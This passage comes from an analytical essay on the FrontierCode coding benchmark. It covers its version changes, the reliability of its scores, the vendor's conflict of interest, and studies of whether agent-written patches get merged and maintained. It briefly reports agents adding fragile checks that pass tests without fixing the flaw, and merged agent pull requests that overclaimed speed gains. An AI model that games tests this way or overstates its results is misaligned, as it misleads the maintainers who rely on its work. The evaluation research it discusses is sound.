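The internet rule can't explain the rise, since it only turns scores into zeros. Neither can chance, because rerunning the same tasks would typically move a score by only about 1.5 points. Epoch AI's summary of version 1.1 gives no reason for the rise and refers to a post by Cognition for the details.

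Scores may have risen because Cognition corrected rubric items that rejected good patches, swapped some of the tasks, updated the harnesses, or gave agents internet access they had lacked. The first possibility matters most for the launch results, because if corrected items account for most of the rise, version 1.0 wrongly failed a lot of good code, and its low false-positive rate came partly from being too strict.

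The two columns probably both show scores, although Pan and colleagues label their table "pass rate". SWE-1.7 has 42.3% in their table and 42.0% in one that Cognition published in September, where the figures for other models match the scores Cognition later gave for version 1.1. Passing patches tend to earn about 92% of the marks, so a pass rate of 42.3% would have meant a score of about 39%. If the table does show pass rates, Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 9 points, because its pass rate on the original Main was 37.3%.

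GPT-5.5's old score comes from a test at xhigh effort. That probably explains little of its gain, because the model scored only 0.6 points higher on Diamond at its best setting.

Claude Opus 4.8 still leads GPT-5.5 in version 1.1, but its lead shrank from the 8.8 points reported in June to 3.5. By the rough method used for the launch scores, a gap between two models on 100 tasks has a margin of error of 7 to 8 points, so version 1.1 no longer shows a clear difference between them.

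Claude Opus 4.8's relative improvement over Claude Opus 4.7 is smaller in the new table. Opus 4.7 scored 38.5% on version 1.1 and Opus 4.8 scored 1.2 times as high, compared with about 2.5 times as high in the scores reported at launch.

### The top score from July to October

| Score on version 1.1 Main | Reported in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 53.4% |
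| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 50.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 54.6% |

LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists a score for Claude Opus 5 that is 7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8's. After that, the top score rose only 1.2 points by October. Weaker models caught up in the meantime, narrowing the range of scores. Pan and colleagues' table in July ranged from 9.4% for SWE-1.6 to 46.5%, while the eight models Cognition compared in October all scored between 43.9% and 54.6%.

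Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4% at medium effort and did worse when it reasoned more. Claude Opus 5.5 seems to behave the same way. Its 54.6% also came from medium effort, and Cognition reports each model at its best setting, so higher settings can't have scored better. Claude Opus 4.8's small drop from xhigh to max effort in June could have been noise, but the same pattern in two more models makes a real effect more likely.

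Overbuilding is one possible cause. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi says Anthropic attributes the model's weaker biology results to its habits of checking its own work unproductively and misjudging the scope of a task, so that it does more than the task needs. A coding agent with these habits could exceed FrontierCode's limits on a patch's scope. thezvi suspects the effort settings in the biology tests were too high, and thinks better instructions could make up for much of the problem.

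Companies can also train against this. Cognition trained its model SWE-2 by rewarding each attempt at a coding task with *R* = *S* − *λC*, where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and *λ* is a penalty that differs between effort levels. At a given effort level, additional work raises the expected reward only if it makes success sufficiently more likely. On version 1.1, SWE-2 took an average of 53 steps per run at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at max. Its predecessor, SWE-1.7, took 127 and scored lower than SWE-2 did at medium.

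### Larger tasks from more projects

Version 2.0 has 132 tasks. Cognition drew them from 55% more repositories than version 1.0 used, which works out at about 56 in total. Each repository supplies an average of 2.4 tasks, down from 4.2, so one project's unusual standards affect the overall score less. The tasks also cover more kinds of work, including security patches and performance optimisations.

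The average reference solution in version 2.0 changes 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1, and the codebases are 25% larger. Changed lines per file therefore rose by only about 13% (1.89 / 1.67). Most of the extra work is in additional files, so an agent has to find more places to edit and keep more connections consistent.

The prompts are still informal and incomplete, and there are 43% more blockers. When Cognition classified its grading criteria, it noticed a group it calls "thoroughness". These criteria cover conditions for correct behaviour that the prompt does not state but that an agent should be able to infer from the instructions and existing code. In Cognition's first example, a bug report covers one code path, but a sibling path has the same bug.

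The online shop can illustrate this. Suppose it has two functions that set a price:

```python
def add_item(basket, name, price):
    basket.append((name, price))

def change_price(basket, index, price):
    name, _ = basket[index]
    basket[index] = (name, price)
```

A user reports that `add_item` accepts negative prices. An agent that adds a check to `add_item` fixes the reported bug, and a hidden test of that function would pass. But a customer can still add tea for 3 and then change the price to −3. A thoroughness criterion would require the agent to fix the function that changes prices as well.

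This demand is fair, because anyone searching the file for code that sets a price would find the second function. But it makes an agent's work harder to judge. In an earlier version of this example, a scope rule confined all changes in `shop.py` to `add_item`, and the complete fix would break that rule. The task's author has to write limits that allow the related repair but still forbid renaming variables unasked. The agent has to decide which changes are allowed without seeing the rubric.

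Partial fixes are a weakness of AI agents, particularly in security work, where an attacker needs only one path that the patch missed. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six recent, serious vulnerabilities. They varied the prompts and had the models work in one shot, with feedback from a validator, or by free exploration. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did.

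Few patches succeeded. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Six difficult vulnerabilities are too few to estimate how often this happens in ordinary work, and both models are older than the ones Cognition tested on version 2.0. Still, thoroughness criteria should catch failures like these, which a narrow test would miss.

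### Eight models on both versions

Cognition published scores on both versions for eight models, each at its best reasoning effort. The version 1.1 scores are for the Main set.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 | 60% |
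| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 | 40% |

The gap between the best and worst scores widened from 10.7 points on version 1.1 to 27.8 on version 2.0. Third place was less than 5 points behind first on version 1.1, but on version 2.0 the top two led the rest by at least 14 points.

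The wider range makes the ranking more reliable. By the same rough method as before, and assuming a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' scores across tasks, only four or five of the 28 pairs of models differ by more than the margin of error on version 1.1, compared with about 18 on version 2.0. The top two models are still too close to separate, and so are Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon, Muse Wonder 1.0 and SWE-2.

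Adding blockers would not by itself have spread the models out like this. This estimate treats scores as pass rates and assumes that version 2.0 had 43% more blockers of the same difficulty, each of which an agent cleared independently. Claude Opus 5.5 would then fall from 54.6% to 0.546^1.43, or about 42%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to about 31%, so the gap would still be about 11 points. Claude Opus 5.5 actually scored slightly better than this estimate, but Kimi K3 scored 13 points worse. Something else in version 2.0, such as the larger changes or the demand for thoroughness, must be especially hard for the weaker models. Scores for each type of criterion would show what is responsible.

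Another possible reason is that some models' scores on version 1.1 overstated their ability. Developers had months to improve their models on that style of task, and some of the public code that the tasks came from may have entered the training data. A new set of tasks would remove part of this advantage. The published scores aren't enough to separate this effect from a real difference in ability on harder work.

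Claude Fable 5.2 has already raised the leading score to 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is 3.6 points above Claude Opus 5.5, a gap small enough that the choice of tasks could explain it.

Cognition also plots scores against the average price of a run to find the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model beats on both price and score. It places Claude Opus 5.5 at the expensive end and models called Luna, Haiku and Sol at the cheap end, and singles out GPT-6.1 Sol as especially good for its price.

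### Cognition grades its own models

Cognition writes and runs FrontierCode, enters its own models, and uses the results in its advertising. It opened its September 10 announcement of SWE-2 by comparing the model's score on FrontierCode 1.1 with Claude Fable 5.1's, and added that SWE-2 costs 64% less.

Cognition has reasons to want good scores for its suppliers' models as well as its own. Devin also runs on models from other companies, including Anthropic, whose models have led the benchmark for most of its history. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) presents Cognition as a satisfied customer. It features Silas Alberti, Cognition's senior vice-president of research, who has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin and also worked on SWE-1.7.

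A company could favour its own model without being dishonest. Pan and colleagues write that Cognition has been refining its principles of good software engineering "both in evaluation, with FrontierCode", and in training SWE-1.7. A team that spends months deciding what a good patch looks like will train its models to produce such patches. The resulting score would reflect real skill, but at meeting a standard that the company had trained for and other developers had to guess.

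The results for SWE-1.7 look a little like this. Cognition built it from Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the further training had these effects:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 | Gain in points | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% | 12.2 | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 8.8 | 32% |
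| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.5% | 77.8% | 4.3 | 16% |

The largest gain in points was on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark. But FrontierCode also had the most room for improvement, and the gain was ordinary relative to that room.

A comparison with GPT-5.5 looks worse for Cognition. Its model SWE-1.7 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on FrontierCode, 42.3% to 43.0%, but solved only 37.7% of the tasks in DeepSWE, another company's benchmark, while GPT-5.5 solved 67%. SWE-1.7 may well be tuned to FrontierCode. But the two benchmarks reward different things, and SWE-1.7 was less than 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

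The imbalance was gone by September. SWE-2 scored 73.0% on DeepSWE, close to GPT-6 Astra's 74.1%. Cognition built SWE-2 from Kimi K3, and the training added 5.8 points on FrontierCode, 4.5 on DeepSWE, 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4. A model trained mainly to score well on one benchmark would not normally improve this evenly.

SWE-2 ranked third of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, where it lost 26.1 points. It probably fell so far because its base model, Kimi K3, is weak on the kind of work that version 2.0 added. Kimi K3, which had none of Cognition's training, lost 26.5 points. SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. If Cognition had trained SWE-2 on the old tasks or on close copies of them, that lead should have shrunk.

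The comparison can't rule out that SWE-2 learned Cognition's general idea of a good patch in training. That would help it on both versions, since the same company made them using largely the same methods. The comparison is also weaker evidence if version 2.0 reuses many of the old tasks.

Seven weeks after Cognition advertised its model SWE-2 as nearly equal to the best models, SWE-2 scored about half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 in the company's version 2.0 table. The September announcement was subtitled "Pushing the Pareto Frontier", but SWE-2 is not among the models that Cognition names on the frontier for version 2.0. Cognition would be unlikely to publish these results if it were rigging the benchmark in its own favour. They are weaker evidence against smaller biases, such as in the kinds of task Cognition selects or the language model it uses as a judge.

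### Will Main pass 80% by June 2027?

On launch day, swyx forecast that models would exceed 80% on Main in less than a year, which sets a deadline of June 8, 2027. The best score rose from 34.3% at launch to 54.6% by October 2026.

Of the 20-point rise over four months, 12 points came from the switch to version 1.1. With both models scored on version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 8.1 points, a gain of about 2 points a month. At that pace, the best score would be around 71% in June 2027. The projection is lower if the pace is measured from Claude Opus 5 in July, because the top score has barely risen since then.

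Later gains may also be harder than a straight-line projection implies. If passing patches continue to earn about 92% of the marks, a score of 80% requires a pass rate of 87%. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate would be about 59%, so the share of failing attempts would have to fall from 41% to 13%. Any rubric items that wrongly reject good patches would also limit the highest possible score, and nobody outside Cognition knows what that limit is.

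The forecast looks more likely to fail than succeed, though a single strong release could change that. In June, Claude Fable 5 raised the best Main score on version 1.0 from 34.3% to 46.3% in one day. There may also be no clear answer at the deadline, because Cognition's public leaderboard now shows version 2.0 and the company may not test 2027 models on the old Main set.

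## Whether a high score means code that projects accept and can maintain

A FrontierCode score estimates how often a careful maintainer would accept a model's first attempt at a change. It does not measure how often projects merge AI-written patches, which depends partly on who submits them and how much time reviewers have. It also does not measure whether merged code is reliable and easy to maintain, because grading ends before users find bugs or developers build on the code.

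### The missing comparison with maintainers' decisions

Even the estimate of what maintainers would accept depends on the assumption that they would merge the patches that clear every blocker and refuse the rest. Lu and colleagues report no test of this assumption.

A blind review like METR's study of SWE-bench patches would test this. Maintainers would decide whether to merge each patch in a mix of passing and failing ones, without knowing which had passed. They should not have written the rubrics themselves, because they would then probably apply the same criteria again.

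METR could mostly ignore the patches that had failed the tests, since nearly all of them were bad. On FrontierCode the failing patches matter much more, because some of them work and break only a rule about design or scope. Suppose maintainers would merge 80% of the patches that pass and 15% of those that fail. Claude Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 14.5% on Diamond, so out of 1,000 patches:

- 145 would pass, and maintainers would merge 116 of them.
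- 855 would fail, and maintainers would merge 128 of them.

The merge rate would be about 24%, well above the pass rate, and FrontierCode would have failed more than half of the merged patches. On Main, the same assumptions give a merge rate of 39%, compared with a pass rate of 37.3%. A small error in how the rubrics treat failing patches therefore distorts the results most on the hardest tasks.

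FrontierCode also lacks a human baseline. Cognition wants to measure how well models would serve "as real independent contributors", so a comparison with people who do that job would be useful. Cognition could give experienced programmers from outside each project the same prompt and repository, and grade their first submissions. If they averaged 60% on version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5% would be about three-quarters of the human score, but if they averaged 95%, it would be less than half.

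The launch announcement contains neither a blind review nor a human baseline, and the account of quality control in version 2.0 adds neither.

Cognition could publish how its own researchers' existing solutions scored, although a handful of its engineers would be a narrow sample. Other maintainers could also rank the four solutions that each author already wrote to calibrate the rubric. If they ranked them without seeing the rubric, their rankings would show whether the scores match anyone's judgement besides the author's.

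### One attempt or several rounds

Most contributors get a chance to fix what a reviewer dislikes. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Qi, Li and colleagues describe a pull request that Devin opened on the scheduling app Cal.com. It cut a function's running time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds and added a test that failed if the function took more than 2 seconds. Three minutes later, a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it about an hour after Devin opened it.

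FrontierCode grades only the first version, so Devin's patch would have scored zero if the rubric had made the tighter limit a blocker.

Qi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Watanabe and colleagues of pull requests written with Claude Code. Projects merged most of them, but nearly half only after a person had revised the code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) puts the merged share in that study at more than 80%. Because people often revise code before it is merged, a benchmark that allows one attempt will tend to understate how much of a model's work eventually gets merged.

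One-attempt scores are still useful to maintainers, because every round of review takes their time. A project that receives twenty AI-written patches a week may care more about how many it can merge unchanged than about how many it could merge after revisions. But the score doesn't measure the share of tasks on which an agent is useful.

### A second benchmark with maintainer-style rules

Without a blind review, the next best evidence is whether a similar benchmark from another company gives similar results. Toptal, which runs a network of freelance experts, released one in November 2026. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tasks from 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. Engineers who know the codebases wrote the tasks and were told to consider the question "would you merge it?" The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution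 changes 471 lines.

Task authors had to invent a change with no public solution and solve it themselves. A task can enter the benchmark only if the reference solution scores 100% and both the untouched project and a patch that only adds a comment score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with patches that the grader must classify correctly, such as valid alternatives or attempts to cheat. Of the 39 experts who took part, 17 have tasks in the final set.

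ExpertCrowd-SWE's scoring resembles FrontierCode's but is more forgiving. A patch earns the total weight of the criteria it meets, unless it fails a blocker or a gate. If it fails a blocker, its score is capped. With a cap of 60%, a patch that meets criteria worth 80% of the marks but fails a blocker would score 60% on ExpertCrowd-SWE and 0 on FrontierCode. If a patch fails a gate, such as a rule against changing the project's own tests, it scores 0 on ExpertCrowd-SWE too.

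Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task in the same general harness. Scores ranged from 32.2% to 67.3%. Cognition has tested five of the seven on version 1.1 of FrontierCode, and three of those on version 2.0. The scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 come from the comparison that Cognition published with SWE-2.

| Model | ExpertCrowd-SWE score | Runs with full marks on ExpertCrowd-SWE | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | FrontierCode 2.0 |
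|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 50.9% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 43.9% | 19.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 48.0% | – |

ExpertCrowd-SWE and FrontierCode 1.1 rank five models in the same order, except that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 swap places. Those two are 0.3 points apart on ExpertCrowd-SWE, far less than the margin of error. Neither benchmark clearly separates Claude Opus 5.5 from GPT-6 Astra.

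The agreement is more impressive because a third benchmark, DeepSWE, gives a different result. DeepSWE grades only what the code does, and Vrdoljak and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gets about half of Claude Opus 5.5's score on ExpertCrowd-SWE and a little over 40% of it on FrontierCode 2.0.

Language models decide less than 1% of the marks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, while swyx estimates that they decide about 60% of FrontierCode's rubric items. A benchmark graded almost entirely by running code would be unlikely to reproduce FrontierCode's ranking so closely if that ranking mostly reflected the judge model's biases.

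The maintainer-style rules are probably not the main reason for the agreement, though. Failed blockers and gates lowered or cancelled the score of about one run in ten on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Without the rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would gain only 3.7 points and the ranking would stay the same. Scores on this benchmark differ mostly because some models complete more of the requested change than others. The rules can still decide scores on individual tasks. On a task about cancelling jobs in the Asynq job queue, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on every run while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

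The detailed results also show that an average score is a poor guide to a single attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, but in all five runs on only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks and in all five runs on 15. A developer who can check several attempts would do better with Claude Opus 5.5, while one who wants to submit the first attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

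ExpertCrowd-SWE also has no human baseline and did not ask maintainers to review the agents' patches. The two benchmarks could therefore be wrong in the same way about what maintainers accept.

### A merge is an imperfect standard too

Qi and colleagues show why counting how many of a model's pull requests real projects merge, instead of using rubrics, would be a poor way to measure quality. They started with 71,677 pull requests that coding agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub repositories, and picked out 1,262 that tried to make a program faster or less wasteful. Projects merged 57% of those on which they had reached a decision. In 61% of the rejections, nobody gave a reason.

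The agent's history with a project predicted whether a patch was accepted better than nearly anything Qi and colleagues measured about the patch. Acceptance rose from between 31 and 37% to 70% with the agent's track record in the repository, and from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent pull requests that the repository had merged before. Patches with tests did no better than those without. Within the same agent and repository, the only property of the patch that still predicted acceptance was how much it deleted. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged patches and 15% in rejected ones.

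Some of this may be sensible, since a maintainer who has merged good patches from an agent has reason to trust the next one, and projects that merge most agent patches may be giving their agents better instructions. But it means that the same patch could be merged in one project and refused in another for reasons that have little to do with the code. Qi and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Duma and colleagues, which found that most agent pull requests get no human review.

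Qi and colleagues then ran 30 of the merged patches to find out whether they delivered the promised improvement:

- 18 did.
- 3 improved performance by less than the pull request had claimed.
- 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

In addition, 14 of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs that its tests didn't cover. The sample is small, so the true share of merged patches with no gain could be from about 17% to 48%. The sample also includes only patches that changed a test.

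Performance is unusually hard to judge by reading code, and the Cal.com maintainers merged Devin's patch without anyone reporting a new measurement. Ordinary bug fixes may fail less often. For performance patches, a good automatic grader could be a better judge than a busy maintainer, because it can measure the speed every time.

Qi and colleagues also tested rejected patches that had reported a measurement. Of the 23 they could run, 6 delivered the claimed improvement. This figure is not directly comparable with the 18 out of 30, because they chose the two groups differently and tested the rejected patches less thoroughly.

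If FrontierCode scores didn't match merge rates on GitHub, either measure could therefore be at fault. A blind review avoids much of this problem because the reviewers don't know who wrote the patch and have time to examine it.

### Can the next agent build on the code?

Projects often need to change merged code again within weeks. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether agents find this harder when another agent wrote the code. They turned 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, into two-step tasks:

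1. They removed the bodies of the functions that the original task would change, leaving only the names and inputs. An agent then rewrote the missing code. They kept its version only if it passed the tests for the old behaviour and had not already solved the original task.
2. An agent attempted the original task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's code. The same tests graded both attempts.

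Because the second step was identical in both cases, any consistent difference in success should come from the code the agent started with. Patel and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks, which gave 16 comparisons. Starting from agent code lowered the success rate in 12, raised it in 3 and made no difference in 1.

The biggest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 46.3% to 38.6%, while GPT-5 gained slightly. The biggest gain was 6.2 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a benchmark of new features, but it was measured on only 16 tasks, so it reflects one more solved task. On average, scores fell most on refactoring (8.2 points) and least on bug fixing (about 4).

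Standard measures of the complexity and length of the agent's code in the first step did not predict which tasks would go wrong. The clearest warning sign was a change in how the code handled bad input. Suppose the online shop has a function that looks up an item by name. If the item doesn't exist, the human version raises an error and the agent's version returns an empty value. Both work when the item exists. But if the next task is to show "item not found" whenever the lookup raises an error, the new code will work with the human version and fail with the agent's.

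When the agent's code contained a difference like this, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed, rather than only the attempt on the agent's code, were 1.83 times as high. But an LLM judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a difference, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

In a FrontierCode rubric, a hidden test of how the code handles invalid input might therefore protect the next developer better than an item on readability or style.

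The experiment may exaggerate the gap. Its tasks come from public repositories, and OpenAI showed that models have memorised some of the human fixes in SWE-bench Verified. A memorised fix fits the original human code but might not fit an agent's rewrite. Patel and colleagues also ran each combination only once per task, and they did not test people working on agent code.

Cognition could run a similar experiment on its own tasks by having agents make a later change to each of several patches that cleared every blocker, some with high scores and some with low ones. If the high-scoring patches were easier to extend, the non-blocking items would be measuring something that matters for maintenance.

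### Bugs found after the merge

To see what happens to agent code in real projects, Xia and Miller followed every line added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded when and why a later commit changed or removed it. They identified agent code by the names and signatures that agents leave in commits, so some of the code they counted as human probably had AI help too.

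The study used hazard ratios to compare how quickly agent-written and human-written lines were changed. A ratio of 1 means that both were changed at the same rate, and 1.5 means that agent lines were changed at a 50% higher rate. For changes of any kind, the ratio was 1.11, with a 95% range of 0.85 to 1.45, so there was no clear difference. For corrective changes, which are bug fixes, security fixes and reversals, it was 1.49, with a 95% range of 1.05 to 2.12.

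In absolute terms, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days of the merge, a difference of 13 lines in every thousand. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agent code. Per line of source code, agent commits also introduced about 1.5 times as many serious security warnings as human commits, according to an automatic scanner that can raise false alarms.

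Commits that only adjusted style or formatting changed agent-written lines at about half the rate of human-written lines. This suggests that the extra work after a merge came mostly from bugs, not appearance. It doesn't prove that the agents' code was tidy, because developers may not have bothered to clean it up.

Review seems to help. For each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, lines written by agents were changed about 6% faster relative to those written by humans. This result is only just statistically significant, and the project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects in total. Projects with careful reviewers may also differ in other ways.

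Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether agent code lasts. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab investigated how much of the disagreement comes from the methods. They ran 88 versions of an analysis of 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. Across these versions they varied nine choices that researchers have to make, such as whether to count each line or each pull request once, and whether renaming a variable counts as a change.

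For Devin, the result depended on the analysis choices. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that projects changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines are not independent, because a single decision can change many of them. If a project deletes an old 5,000-line feature, the analysis records 5,000 changes. When Rahman and colleagues accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together, only 3 of the 22 analyses still found a difference, about as many as randomly shuffling the labels produced. Comparisons within the same repository found no difference.

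The result was steadier for agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot in this data. Projects tended to keep these agents' code unchanged for longer than human code, and the choices changed the size of the effect but almost never its direction.

Xia and Miller had already compared code within repositories and allowed for shared fates, so those objections don't apply to their study. When Rahman and colleagues repeated its design on their own data, they too found no significant difference in the overall rate of change. But the extra bug fixing depended on how they sorted commits into bug fixes and other work. Simple keyword rules often disagreed with human labels, while language models agreed with those labels about as well as two people agree with each other. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases. Their classifier agreed very well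 with one author's labels, but they checked only 100 commits.

The finding that agent code needs more bug fixes is plausible but not settled. Survival is an ambiguous sign of quality, because code can last for years either because it is excellent or because people are afraid to change it. None of these studies separates code that would have scored well on FrontierCode from code that would have failed, and most of the code came from models older than today's best.

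### From famous open-source projects to company code

Lu and colleagues are confident that enterprises can trust FrontierCode to evaluate whether a model is ready for production. This is a large extrapolation from a benchmark based on 36 well-known open-source repositories.

Much of what those maintainers ask for, such as reusing existing functions and writing useful tests, would be welcome anywhere. Some of the projects are themselves company products, such as Budibase, whose chief technical officer helped write tasks. Cognition also says version 2.0 addresses problems it has seen while deploying Devin, such as agents that misjudge what a user wants or ignore unstated constraints.

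But a company's unstated constraints are often harder to discover. Outsiders have to be able to contribute to an open-source project, so much of the necessary knowledge is in the code, the written guidelines or old public discussions. In a company, the reason for a strange rule may exist only in a private chat or a colleague's memory. FrontierCode's standard, that an agent should be able to infer what it isn't told, works less well when the information isn't in the repository.

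Models are also more familiar with public code than with private code. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that even their newly written tasks use repositories that were probably in the training data. Early scores on SWE-Bench Pro were lower on private code from startups than on public problems. Familiarity probably explains part of that gap, though the private problems may also have been harder in other ways. Xia and Miller warn that their findings may not apply to closed-source software.

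Standards can be stricter or looser depending on the project. A volunteer who accepts a stranger's patch may have to maintain it alone for years, so they have good reason to be strict about design. A startup testing an idea may merge clumsy code that it expects to delete next month. A bank might accept the same clumsy style but refuse any change without a security review and a plan for undoing it, neither of which can be judged from the patch.

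FrontierCode's ranking of models probably carries over to a company's own code better than its scores do. FrontierCode and ExpertCrowd-SWE have different authors, tasks and harnesses, but they rank the models tested on both in nearly the same order. A model that does much better than another on both benchmarks is therefore likely to do better on the company's code, but a score of 45% gives little idea of how many of a model's patches the company would merge.

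A company can find out whether its own reviewers would accept a model's code by testing models on its own work. It could take 30 recent changes, have the engineers who reviewed them write down what would have made them refuse a patch, and then ask other engineers to judge the models' attempts blind. With one attempt per task and a merge rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. A test of this size could show whether reviewers would accept most of a model's patches or hardly any, but it would be too imprecise for choosing between two leading models.
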